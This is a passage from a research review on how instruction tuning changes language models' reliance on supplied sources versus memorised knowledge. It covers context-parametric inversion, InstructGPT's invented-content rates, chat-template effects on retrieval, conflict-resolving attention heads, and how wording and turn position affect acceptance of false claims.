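Another possible explanation for the loss of instruction following is that the model learned to give short answers. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, provide the closest evidence on newer models. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini) on 9,600 question-answer pairs, once with technical facts and once with biomedical ones. The prompts contained no source, so the training did not teach the models to stick to one. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the models' own answers to general instructions.

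IFEval scores fell by 45 points on average across the six combinations of model and subject, and the median response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. After the biomedical training, SmolLM3 was told to write a letter, all in lower case, urging a friend to vote, and it answered with a single eight-word sentence that began with a capital letter. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Those scores hardly changed when they were calculated by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the training had apparently changed how the models responded without reducing their knowledge.

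These results also bear on the concern that GPT-4 merely rewards detail, because IFEval uses no model judge. The pass rate on IFEval fell by only 11 points for constraints on length but by 55 points or more for those requiring a particular format, opening or ending, so a model that learns to be terse also gets worse at following instructions unrelated to length. Still, across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose responses had shrunk most had generally lost the most accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on IFEval. In a separate comparison, however, Shi and colleagues found that one method preserved the length of a model's mathematical solutions but still lowered its score by 4.3 points, so keeping responses long is not enough to preserve accuracy.

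*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a smaller drop in instruction following for a larger model. Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on new knowledge lowered its IFEval score by 14.87 points. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones, the score fell by 4.80 points, though the model also learned less of the new material. The size of the drop therefore depends heavily on the training method as well as the data.

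Learning to stick to a source may not have caused Vicuna's decline. Its source-dependent training data consisted largely of short responses, and training on short factual answers can seriously damage instruction following even without a source. To separate the effect of brevity from that of using a source, an experimenter would have to train one model on long answers drawn from a source and another on short answers without one. If the first model kept its ability to follow instructions and the second lost it, brevity would be the cause. Wu and colleagues had no such data, and they list the absence of long-form question answering among their study's limitations.

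Other training methods might also avoid the problem. *Context-DPO* (2024) describes using preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, to make a model follow its source. The paper reports that instruction following also improved. But the test prompts told the model to answer questions from edited facts, which is close to what the training rewarded. The result doesn't show that the model would still do well on other tasks, such as writing a letter.

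### The lack of a replication

No published study appears to have repeated the two-stage experiment on newer models. The original two models both have 7 billion parameters and belong to one family, since Vicuna is a fine-tuned LLaMA. In the notes to their code repository, Wu and colleagues mention similar results for Llama-2 and Falcon but give no figures, and they invite others to check the findings on much newer models. The notes, last changed in July 2024, still list the code and data as "coming soon", so anyone repeating the experiment would have to rebuild it from the paper.

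In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of whether instruction tuning harms faithfulness. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that differ only in their central claim, which a model is likely to accept in one version and reject in the other. A faithful summary reports the claim in both cases. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the base model Llama-3.1-8B on Tulu 3, a public collection of training data. The resulting model was faithful 9.7 percentage points less often when the document contradicted its beliefs. Removing the safety examples from the training data reduced the gap only to 8.7 points.

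This gap is between two kinds of document after fine-tuning, so it can't be compared directly with the drop from 0.82 to 0.55, which is a fall from an earlier level. Zahraei and colleagues also looked for change over time. Using a fixed set of summaries, they measured how often successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, from the base model to the finished assistant, preferred a faithful summary to an unfaithful one. On documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, the finished assistant preferred the faithful summary less often than the base model had, and the sharpest dip came after preference training. On factual and mathematical claims, and on matters of opinion, it did so more often than the base model.

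A general loss of faithfulness would have appeared in all of these categories, so the evidence for newer models points to a narrower problem with content that the model has learned to treat as dangerous or offensive. These results don't contradict the older ones, because OLMo-3 went through a full modern training pipeline rather than a stage of open requests with every source removed. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examines a related loss, discussed below in the comparison of released models.

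A replication should also record scores throughout each stage. When Wu and colleagues recorded them during LLaMA's source-dependent training, they were surprised to find that faithfulness on the extractive tasks gradually declined while accuracy rose. The model had not yet been trained on any of the instruction-following data, so the decline cannot be explained by a switch to open requests or by forgetting between stages.

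## Why reliance on the source rises and then falls during training

A model can come to rely less on its source within a single stage of training, even when the dataset stays the same. Wu and colleagues saw signs of this when LLaMA became less faithful during source-dependent training. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) reports a similar decline during instruction tuning. The models relied on the source more at first and then less, while their scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. Goyal and colleagues named this pattern context-parametric inversion.

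### What happens during instruction tuning

The experiments used three open models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) and three public instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca). Every 50 training steps, Goyal and colleagues gave the model prompts that contained a knowledge conflict and counted how often it gave the source's answer and how often it gave the memorised one. In one passage, the Afghan government moves its capital from Kabul to Herat after an earthquake in 2030, and the model must name the capital of Afghanistan. In another, the physicist Enrico Fermi paints the *Mona Lisa*. Another set of prompts has no passage. For example, the model must complete a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". A model that answers "fonder" has followed the familiar phrase instead of the instruction, so the test measures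 instruction following as much as use of a source.

Goyal and colleagues measured ordinary progress by averaging scores on four benchmarks, which cover mathematics (GSM8k), general knowledge (MMLU), reasoning (ARC-Challenge) and reading comprehension (SQuAD). They show that reliance on the source rose and then fell for Llama2-7B on all three datasets, for Pythia-6.9B on TULU and Alpaca, and for Mistral-7B on UltraChat. They note that the decline began early in training and that the benchmark average kept rising long afterwards.

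Most of these results are plotted as curves without printed values, so their scale can be read only roughly from the axes. For Llama2-7B trained on Alpaca, the benchmark average ranges from about 0.48 to 0.54, while accuracy on a conflict test about national capitals ranges from about 0.45 to 0.75. Changes in context reliance can thus be much larger than the accompanying benchmark gains.

A developer who keeps the version with the best benchmark average will tend to choose one whose reliance on context is past its peak. Including SQuAD in the average doesn't prevent this, because its passages generally agree with the facts, and a model can score as well by recalling the right answer as by reading it in the passage.

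### Explanations that fail

Context reliance fell in much the same way when Goyal and colleagues added "Answer the question based on the input context only" to the prompt, so the fall was not due to the lack of an instruction to use the source. Most of the runs used LoRA, but the pattern also appeared when they trained all the weights of Llama2-7B on TULU, so the training method was not responsible either.

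Another possible explanation for the fall is that the model memorises facts from the instruction data that contradict the test passages. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mention countries or their capitals, and a model recently trained on the fact that Paris is the capital of France may be less likely to follow a passage that says it is Lyon. Goyal and colleagues removed those examples and trained again. Accuracy on the capitals test still rose and then fell, so the model was relying more on memory even for facts it had not seen during fine-tuning.

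A shortage of examples with a source in the instruction data is unlikely to be the only reason context reliance falls. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples include a source, and most of the others ask the model to answer from what it knows. But context reliance also rose and then fell when Goyal and colleagues trained on that 30% alone. The same happened with SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word. The SQuAD result is more surprising, because developers would normally add reading-comprehension data to make a model use its source.

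The fall in reliance on the source that Goyal and colleagues found can be true alongside the finding by Lee and colleagues that models trained with a source attend to it more and depend less on stored knowledge. Goyal and colleagues compared a model with earlier versions of itself, whereas Lee and colleagues compared training with a source against training without one. A model trained on SQuAD could decline from its own peak and still use sources better than a model that never trained with any.

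### When an example needs its source

An example can include a source without giving the model any reason to read it. Goyal and colleagues therefore sort instruction data by what the model needs in order to predict the answer:

| Kind of example | Illustration | Their term |
|---|---|---|
| The source is needed | List the top five players, given a table of scores | Context-critical |
| The source repeats what the model knows | Which country does Lionel Messi play for, given an overview of his career? | Non-context-critical |
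| There is no source | What is the capital of Thailand? | Parametric, or subject-critical |

A source can also become redundant partway through an answer. During training, the model predicts each token after seeing the correct tokens before it (teacher forcing). Suppose the request is for the five top scorers from a country, and the source is the country's name. The model needs the source to produce the first player, but that player's name then indicates the country, so the model can recall the other four without the source. Since the loss is a sum over tokens, training on one response can reinforce reading the source at some tokens and recall at others.

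To tell the examples apart, Goyal and colleagues hid the source and measured the perplexity of the training answer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so an answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 has a perplexity of about 2.8. If the answer has low perplexity without the source, the model could have produced much of it anyway.

They then removed the 25% of Alpaca examples with the lowest perplexity and trained on the rest. This time context reliance barely fell, and when they did the same with SQuAD, it didn't fall at all. This is their best evidence for the cause. The smaller dataset can't easily explain the result, because the earlier run on 30% of Alpaca used far less data and still showed the decline. Some doubt remains because removing low-perplexity answers changes more than how often the source is redundant. Those answers are also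 the easiest to predict, and they may be shorter or more formulaic than the others.

The same distinction reconciles these results with *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, which does attribute the decline to a shortage of suitable examples. The paper found that examples whose responses depend on the context were rare in all three of its instruction datasets, and it concludes that models learn from such data to give the user's text less weight. Goyal and colleagues showed that examples that merely come with a source aren't enough, so reliance on the source probably depends on how many examples need it for the response.

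### A model with one layer

Context reliance rises at first, although it should fall from the first step if redundant sources push a model towards its memory. Goyal and colleagues explain this using a transformer (the architecture of current language models) with only one layer and one attention head. Attention determines how much each token in the prompt contributes to the next prediction.

The prompt has three tokens: a source *c*, a subject *s* and a relation *r*, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". In training, the right answer is always *c*. The model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, are

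$$z = \alpha_c\,v(c) + \alpha_s\,v(s) + \alpha_r\,v(r)$$

Here the α's are attention weights, which add up to 1, and *v*(*x*) is the list of scores that token *x* gives to every possible answer. Fine-tuning adjusts only the weights W that determine the attention, so *v* stays fixed.

The main result rests on several assumptions:

- At the start, the model divides its attention equally between source and subject and gives none to the relation.
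- In examples that need the source, the subject favours no answer. The source on its own would give the right answer a probability of δ_C.
- In examples where the source is redundant, the subject on its own would give the right answer a probability of δ_M, which is more than twice δ_C.
- There are at least as many examples that need the source as examples that don't. (The proof uses equal numbers.)
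- All source tokens have a component θ_C in common, all subject tokens have a component θ_S in common, and the tokens are otherwise unrelated.

Because of the shared components, learning to attend to one source also increases the model's attention to sources it has never seen.

Let *g_C*(*t*) be the direction in which training pushes attention to sources after *t* steps, and *g_S*(*t*) the same for subjects. With L as the loss and φ(*r*) as the vector that represents the relation token,

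$$g_C(t) = \theta_C^\top\left[-\nabla_W L(W^{(t)})\right]\phi(r)$$

and *g_S* has θ_S in place of θ_C. Goyal and colleagues prove that for some learning rate (the size of each training step)

$$g_C(0) > 0 > g_C(1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad g_S(0) < 0 < g_S(1)$$

In words, the first training step moves attention from the subject to the source, and the second moves some of it back.

They then consider a test prompt in which the source gives *c* but the model has memorised a different answer, *a*. The share of probability that goes to the source's answer is

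$$M^{(t)} = \frac{P_t(c)}{P_t(c) + P_t(a)}$$

and they prove that M⁽¹⁾ is greater than both M⁽⁰⁾ and M⁽²⁾. An illustration with invented scores shows the effect. The prompt is "Chiang Mai, Thailand, capital". The source token adds 4 to the score of "Chiang Mai" and the subject token adds 6 to that of "Bangkok", each multiplied by its attention weight.

| | Attention to source | Logit, Chiang Mai | Logit, Bangkok | M |
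|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.27 |
| After one step | 0.80 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.88 |
| After two steps | 0.65 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.62 |

The model first answers from memory, then switches to the source, and then becomes less certain about the source. In this illustration M ends above its starting point, but the theorem does not compare M⁽²⁾ with M⁽⁰⁾, so it leaves open whether fine-tuning does net harm.

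### Why the push changes direction

The reversal depends on how strongly each example influences training. The loss for a one-token answer is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the right answer. The slope of this loss with respect to that answer's logit is −(1 − *p*), so training raises the logit by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*.

In the one-layer model, the push that an example exerts on attention to sources simplifies to

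$$\frac{\alpha_c\,\alpha_s}{\sqrt{2}}\,(1-p)\,\big[v_a(c) - v_a(s)\big]$$

where *v_a*(*c*) and *v_a*(*s*) are the scores that source and subject give to the right answer. The bracket is positive when the source is the better guide and negative when the subject is. Examples that need their source thus push attention towards it, and examples with a redundant source push attention away from it.

To illustrate, again with invented numbers, suppose the two kinds of example are equally common in the data and the other factors in the formula are the same size for both, so that only 1 − *p* differs.

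| | Early *p* | Early push | Later *p* | Later push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source needed | 0.10 | 0.90 towards the source | 0.95 | 0.05 towards the source |
| Source redundant | 0.50 | 0.50 towards the subject | 0.80 | 0.20 towards the subject |
| Net effect of one pair | | 0.40 towards the source | | 0.15 towards the subject |

Early in training, the model does badly on examples that need the source, because it can't answer them from memory, and these examples account for most of the loss. Once it has learned to read answers off the source, they contribute little to further learning. Most of the remaining loss comes from examples where memory helps, so training reduces it by making the model rely more on memory. Reliance on the source can therefore fall even if no example rewards ignoring it outright.

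Goyal and colleagues prove that adding an example with no source, whose fact the model has already memorised, further increases the first step's push towards subjects and leaves the push towards sources unchanged. They also consider training the weights behind *v*, which the main theorem holds fixed. A single step then strengthens the link between a subject and its answer, so an example that needed its source begins to need it less. Repeated passes over the same data could therefore make more of its sources redundant.

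Other work gives some support to the idea that a model comes to depend on whatever lowers its loss most easily. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes the opposite outcome in small synthetic pretraining runs, where models saw demonstrations of a task in their context. With longer contexts, models relied increasingly on the demonstrations for bitwise and string operations, and failed when the demonstrations were misleading. Context length made no difference for an arithmetic task. The paper's measurements suggest that dependence grew where the demonstrations offered a simpler solution than learning the rule. In the other direction, *Contrast Matters* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Singh and colleagues that the ability to learn from examples in the prompt can fade with continued training, as models store the answers in their weights.

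### From two training steps to a real model

The theorem supports a narrower claim than the account based on 1 − *p*. The later probabilities in the illustration could not occur in the model that the theorem describes. With *v* fixed, the highest probability that model can give the right answer on an example that needs its source is δ_C, which it reaches by putting all its attention on the source. δ_C must be below one half, because δ_M is more than twice as large and cannot exceed 1.

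The reversal in the proof comes from another factor in the formula, the product α_cα_s, which approaches zero when nearly all attention is in one place. The proof assumes a learning rate so large that the first step moves almost all attention to the source. The shift is slightly more complete in examples that need the source, so their push shrinks faster. But attention in the two groups differs only because each example contributes a little to its own update, and that contribution shrinks as the dataset grows. The required learning rate therefore rises roughly in proportion to the number of examples. The theorem shows that a reversal is possible, but it does not establish that one would occur at the settings developers use.

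The assumption about redundant sources also may not always hold. It implies that memory is a much better guide than the source whenever both contain the answer. This is plausible when the question is about Messi and the source is a long overview of his career. It is less obviously true of SQuAD, where the model can copy the answer from the passage, yet context reliance fell there too.

Goyal and colleagues found that, as predicted, Llama2-7B's attention to the source, averaged over all layers, rose and then fell during training on Alpaca. They treat this only as a correlation. In a deep network, each layer passes information from the source to other tokens, so a later layer can use the source without attending to it directly. For released models, *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) traces the change to altered weighting of the same attention heads. The filtering experiment is stronger evidence than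 the attention curve because it changed the suspected cause. However, the remedies that Goyal and colleagues derived from their analysis brought only limited gains.

The models Goyal and colleagues tested are also small and several years old. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of the five models tested followed a single conflicting source between 94% and 100% of the time. In such models, any decline during training was slight, or later training repaired it. The wording of the source may matter as well. The same paper cites earlier work in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time, and it notes that crudely swapping one name for another can make a passage look implausible. Many of the passages Goyal and colleagues used are fluent but absurd, for example presenting Julius Caesar as the author of *Hamlet*.

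Conclusions about summaries are even harder to draw. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that conflict with stored knowledge has little effect on tasks that need little of that knowledge but substantially harms performance on tasks that need a lot. Summarising a news item is mostly a task of the first kind. A summary can also be unfaithful when there is no conflict. The Forth Bridge article gives no opening date, so a model that adds "1890" to its summary is not choosing its memory over the source. M cannot detect this error because it only compares two rival answers to one question.

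The argument about 1 − *p* might extend to such additions. When a training summary includes a detail that its article lacks, as many in XSum do, the tokens for that detail resemble examples with no source. Goyal and colleagues did not test this, since their experiments covered only knowledge conflicts. A test could save a model at regular intervals during instruction tuning and have people count the unsupported claims in its summaries at each point. If the count fell while context reliance rose, then climbed as reliance declined, the two failures would probably share a cause.

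## Comparing released models before and after instruction tuning

Many developers release both a base model and the assistant they built from it, so researchers can compare the two without training anything themselves. These comparisons cover more model families than the training experiments above, and some use newer models. At first sight, the results disagree. Some researchers found that the assistant sticks to its source better than the base model, some found that it does worse, and others found that the result depends on how the source is worded or whose turn in the conversation it appears in.

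### InstructGPT, stage by stage

An early comparison is between the base model GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a set of assistants that OpenAI built from it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages of training. First, OpenAI used supervised learning to fine-tune GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with responses written by contractors. The contractors then ranked alternative responses to further prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to increase the scores that the reward model gave the assistant's responses.

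Contractors also checked responses for invented content on tasks such as summarisation, where the output should contain nothing that the input lacks. They found it in 41% of GPT-3's responses and 21% of InstructGPT's. The post that announced the models, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), included a table that separates the stages. OpenAI gives these rates for all model sizes together:

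| Model | Responses with invented content |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT, after reinforcement learning | 17.2% |

The two rates for InstructGPT (21% and 17.2%) may differ because OpenAI trained two versions with reinforcement learning and also continued to train one of them on GPT-3's original training text. Supervised fine-tuning cut the rate by about four-fifths, and reinforcement learning then at least doubled it, whichever figure is used.

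In Wu and colleagues' experiments, supervised training had the opposite effect, making LLaMA-7B less faithful after it learned from open requests. The starting points explain much of the difference. LLaMA had already learned source-dependent tasks before this training, whereas GPT-3 had had no fine-tuning and sometimes failed to recognise a task at all. For example, when asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options. Ouyang and colleagues say that their test prompts, which customers had written for InstructGPT, probably also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The training data differed too. Wu and colleagues removed examples that came with a source, but about 9% of the customer prompts in OpenAI's ranking data asked for a summary, an extract or an answer from a supplied text.

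The rise in invented content during reinforcement learning is closer to the trade-off that Wu and colleagues describe. OpenAI prioritised helpfulness during training, but asked the contractors to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A reward model trained to prioritise helpfulness could give a higher score to a response that adds a useful detail from outside the source. Response length may also have contributed, because the contractors gave each response a single yes-or-no label for invented content, so a longer response had more chances to fail. In a separate test of toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the supervised model was writing very short responses, which would also help keep its rate of invented content low.

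The same models did worse on standard reading comprehension. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage cannot answer, for which the model has to reply "Not in background". DROP requires counting, sorting or arithmetic with facts from the passage. These are the F1 scores of the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | Reinforcement learning | Same, with original text |
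|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, no examples in the prompt | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

F1 counts word overlap, so a correct answer written as a full sentence loses points. Worked examples in the prompt show the expected format. With them, the supervised model matched GPT-3 on DROP, so its lower score without them seems to reflect a change of style. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone stayed well below GPT-3 even with examples, so it had either lost some reading skill or kept answering in its own style.

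InstructGPT made up less information than GPT-3, but one version also scored far lower on questions about a passage. Running only one of these tests would have shown only part of the difference between the models.

### Finding a planted sentence

GPT-3 has trouble recognising tasks, so it is hard to compare it fairly with an assistant. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (NeurIPS 2025) reduces this problem by using a needle-in-a-haystack test, which requires little instruction following. The researchers planted one sentence, which recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, in a long irrelevant text and asked a question that the sentence answers. They repeated this with 20 text lengths and 20 positions, and scored each answer by the share of expected keywords it contained.

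The study covers eight base models from five families, along with their official assistants. The researchers tested each assistant with and without its chat template, the markers that show which text is the user's and which is the assistant's. Developers use these markers throughout instruction tuning and when people talk to the finished model, so ordinary users never encounter the assistant without them.

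Most of the assistants did worse than their base models with the template and recovered without it. Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the keywords with the template and 95.8% without it, compared with about 99% for its base model. In the pair with the largest drop, recall fell from 100% for the base model to 84.7% for the assistant with its template, but reached 99.3% when the researchers removed the markers. One assistant did better than its base model even with the template (95.6% against 86.9%).

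The weights of these assistants therefore still support retrieval from a long text, but the template markers cause the assistants to use this ability less. The loss may be repairable, but it still affects users, because their prompts always include the template.

To find out how the markers have this effect, the researchers measured attention as the model produced the first token of its answer. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, and each head distributes its own attention over the preceding tokens. The researchers picked the head in a middle layer that attended most to the user's text. In every assistant, the template reduced this head's attention to the user's text and increased its attention to the opening words of the answer, which the test had supplied in the assistant's turn. But Llama-3 and Gemma-2 showed the same shift at text lengths where their recall was perfect,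 so a head can attend less to the user's text without making the answer worse.

The researchers then tried to reverse the shift. In one head per layer, they multiplied attention to everything outside the user's text by a factor below 1 and rescaled the result so that it still added up to 1. For example, if 60% of the attention went to the user's text, a factor of 0.5 would raise that share to 75%. They tested two models with the template on:

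| Model and test | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, planted sentence | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, planted sentence | 0.921 | 0.938 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, QuAC | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, QuAC | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, DROP | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, DROP | 46.2 | 45.8 |

QuAC mainly tests retrieval, because the model has to find passages that answer open-ended questions. The paper concludes that steering helps simple retrieval and harms tasks like DROP that combine retrieval with other skills, but changes of less than half a point are weak support for this. The result for the planted sentence is better supported, although the researchers chose the factor that worked best on that same test. Even then, steering closed less than half of the gap between the 13B model's results with and without the template. Reduced attention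 to the user is at most part of the explanation, and the paper treats it as a correlate.

The study also includes a controlled comparison, which the official assistants cannot provide. The researchers fine-tuned the same base models on three public instruction datasets and tested the results:

| Training data | Llama-2-7B, planted sentence | Llama-3-8B, planted sentence | Llama-2-7B, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
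| ShareGPT | 0.34 | 0.90 | 76.8 |
| WizardLM | 0.74 | 0.98 | 82.9 |
| UltraChat | 0.99 | 1.00 | 83.8 |

The texts for the WizardLM models were shorter, and the UltraChat models received a simpler prompt on SQuAD. These differences can't easily explain the gap between 0.34 and 0.99, because the ShareGPT and UltraChat models searched texts of the same maximum length. So the choice of instruction data can matter far more than whether a model has been instruction-tuned at all. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* proposes using a special token to mark training examples that rely on the user's text.

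### Terse claims and coherent passages

Unlike the planted-sentence test, *Rewired or Gated?* (September 2026) examines sources that contradict the model's stored knowledge. It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B on 764 to 870 prompts about athletes' sports, countries' official languages, companies' headquarters and capital cities.

The researchers stated each false fact in two ways. The terse version is one sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." The coherent version wraps the same claim in detail, describing Messi as a professional player whom an NBA team drafted and whom fans admire for his play on the court. The measure is context reliance, here the share of all prompts on which the model gave the source's answer:

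| Model | Wording | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Terse | 0.675 | 0.263 |
| Llama | Coherent | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Qwen | Terse | 0.645 | 0.220 |
| Qwen | Coherent | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| Gemma | Terse | 0.870 | 0.369 |
| Gemma | Coherent | 0.997 | 0.992 |

Instruction tuning made all three models much less likely to accept a bare false claim, but it hardly changed their response to a false passage. Some of the drop came from tuned models choosing neither answer. Gemma did this on 48 prompts, up from none before tuning, which could explain at most about 6 of the 50 points it lost. Most of the rest of the drop came from a shift to the memorised answer.

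The paper calls this a calibrated response because the claims are false and unsupported. It also says the assistants had not learned to ignore true statements, but the experiment can't establish that because every statement in it was false. If a company moved its headquarters last month and a user mentions the move in one sentence, the model gets a short claim that contradicts its memory, just as it does in the test. An assistant that rejects three in four such claims would often reject this true claim too.

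It's also unclear why the longer version is so persuasive. It provides apparent evidence, but it also repeats the false answer and surrounds it with related words such as "NBA" and "court". Either the evidence or the wording could raise the probability of "basketball". Testing a passage that repeats the claim without adding evidence would help separate the two effects.

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested many more wordings. They wrote a false version of each of 3,462 facts and expressed it in 19 ways, which gave 65,778 statements. Some wordings assert the claim outright, some cite an authority, and some only hint at it ("My brother believes the capital of France is London"). After each statement, the model answered two yes-or-no questions, such as whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. It counted as persuaded only if it rejected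 Paris and accepted London, so a model that answered yes to both did not count.

The 18 models ranged from 1 to 30 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Base models were generally at least as easy to persuade as their instruction-tuned versions, though Qwen3-8B was an exception. Larger models tended to be harder to persuade. On average across the models, commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and appeals to authority were among the most effective wordings, while reports of someone else's belief and expressions of doubt were among the least effective.

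These results fit those for terse claims in *Rewired or Gated?*, since most of the statements are only a sentence long. They also show why a lower score can be better. If a prompt says only that someone's brother believes London is the capital of France, a model that answers "Paris" has not contradicted the prompt. When Du and colleagues count such an answer as a failure to follow the context, they are measuring persuasion, which overlaps with faithfulness only where the text asserts the claim.

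### The same attention heads with different influence

A model that rejects a claim it would have accepted before instruction tuning might have developed new mechanisms for resolving conflicts between the prompt and its stored knowledge, or it might use the existing mechanisms differently. *Rewired or Gated?* calls the first possibility rewiring and the second gating. Earlier research had found that a small number of attention heads in the later layers resolve most of these conflicts. Context heads promote the answer in the prompt, memory heads promote the stored answer, and some heads do both.

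The researchers gave every head a score for how far a small change in its output moves the model towards one answer or the other. They then compared the ten most influential heads in the base model with the ten in the assistant, using the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{\text{heads on both lists}}{\text{heads on either list}}$$

The index was between 0.67 and 0.82 for the three pairs, which means that eight or nine of the ten heads on each list were the same. The ranking of all heads by importance also changed little (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.91), and only two or three heads per pair switched between favouring the context and favouring memory. The connections between heads overlapped less, with indices of 0.61 for Llama, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. All of these values are above 0.3, the level below which the researchers had decided before the analysis to call a result rewiring.

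Overlapping lists show only that the same heads are correlated with the decision. To test whether the heads cause it, the researchers amplified or suppressed them and measured context reliance again. Suppressing the five strongest context heads lowered context reliance by 0.83 in the Gemma base model, 0.41 in Qwen and 0.31 in Llama, while suppressing five randomly chosen late heads left it essentially unchanged. Suppressing the five strongest memory heads raised it by between 0.04 and 0.25. Across six interventions on six models, the change was always in the predicted direction. The paper puts the odds of this happening by chance at about 1 in 2³⁶. The comparison with random heads is convincing without that calculation, which wrongly treats the 36 results as independent even though they involve overlapping sets of heads in closely related models.

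This is good evidence that instruction tuning kept the heads that settle conflicts. The evidence that it changed their relative strength is less direct. The researchers scored each head's role as

$$S = \frac{\text{pull to context} - \text{pull to memory}}{|\text{pull to context}| + |\text{pull to memory}|}$$

and found that the average score barely moved (by −0.009, +0.003 and −0.046). The score is a ratio, so it can't register a change in strength. A head with pulls of 3 and 1 scores 0.5, and so does one with pulls of 6 and 2. Reweighting is the natural explanation if the heads and their roles stay the same while the behaviour changes, but the heads could also be receiving different information from earlier layers. The paper itself cites research that locates most of the changes from instruction tuning in the lower and middle layers.

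Either way, the finding is consistent with the recovery of planted sentences after the chat template was removed. In both cases, the assistant kept the mechanism the base model uses to read its source, and tuning changed how much influence that mechanism had.

### Whose turn the claim appears in

So far, instruction tuning seems to make models more resistant to what a user tells them, at least when the user is brief. Han, Jang and colleagues (ACL 2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*. They gave models multiple-choice questions along with a paragraph arguing for a wrong option. They then measured how often a model switched to that option on questions it had answered correctly without the paragraph.

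The paragraph appeared in the same user turn as the question, in a separate user turn, or in an earlier turn attributed to the assistant. The four base models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) all accepted the false option most often when it came from the assistant. This may be because a base model continues a transcript, and speakers in a transcript usually stand by what they said earlier. After instruction tuning, all of the models except Qwen2.5-7B accepted it most often when it came in a separate user turn.

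Every assistant was more susceptible when the paragraph and the question were in separate turns than when they were together. The difference was 5 to 8 percentage points for most models and averaged 22 points for Mistral. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which have no public base versions, were also more susceptible to a paragraph from the user than to one from the assistant.

Han and colleagues' results support the claim that instruction tuning shifts influence from the assistant's turn to the user's, but not their broader conclusion that it makes models more susceptible to misinformation from users. The ranking of the three positions changed within each model, but a ranking doesn't show how often a model accepts misinformation. Suppose a base model accepts 80% of false paragraphs from the assistant and 75% from the user, and its tuned version accepts 50% and 65%. The user's turn now ranks above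 the assistant's, yet the tuned model is harder to mislead in both positions.

The shift also weakened in most cases as the false text grew from one paragraph to three. The difference in influence between the user's turn and the assistant's turn narrowed, and in some models the assistant's turn became more influential again. Adding a simple warning about misinformation to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) made the two proprietary models less susceptible but had no significant effect on the four open ones.

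### How the results fit together

The difference in tasks explains the clearest disagreement. GPT-3 invented content in two-fifths of its responses to source-bound requests, partly because it didn't reliably follow the request, so fine-tuning had a lot to improve. Most of the base models in the planted-sentence test already recalled nearly everything, so any change from fine-tuning was likely to be for the worse. An assistant can therefore be better than its base model at summarizing a text without adding to it, but worse at finding one sentence in a long document.

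The results of the studies of false claims differ mostly because of how the claims were worded. Han and colleagues used whole paragraphs of argument, which resemble the coherent passages that both base models and assistants followed in *Rewired or Gated?*. The assistants that readily accepted those paragraphs may still be sceptical of a single sentence. For example, an assistant told in one sentence that the Forth Bridge opened in 1980 may well still answer 1890, but it will probably answer 1980 if the user pastes in a fluent article describing an opening ceremony that year.

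The findings on the chat template are harder to reconcile. One study found that the template draws attention away from the user's text, and another found that tuned models give most weight to the user's turn. The first study compared the same text with and without the template, while the second kept the template and moved the text from one speaker's turn to another's. Both findings could hold if the template reduces the influence of everything the user supplies and reduces that of an earlier assistant turn even more. Testing a false paragraph in each position, with and without the template, would show whether it does.

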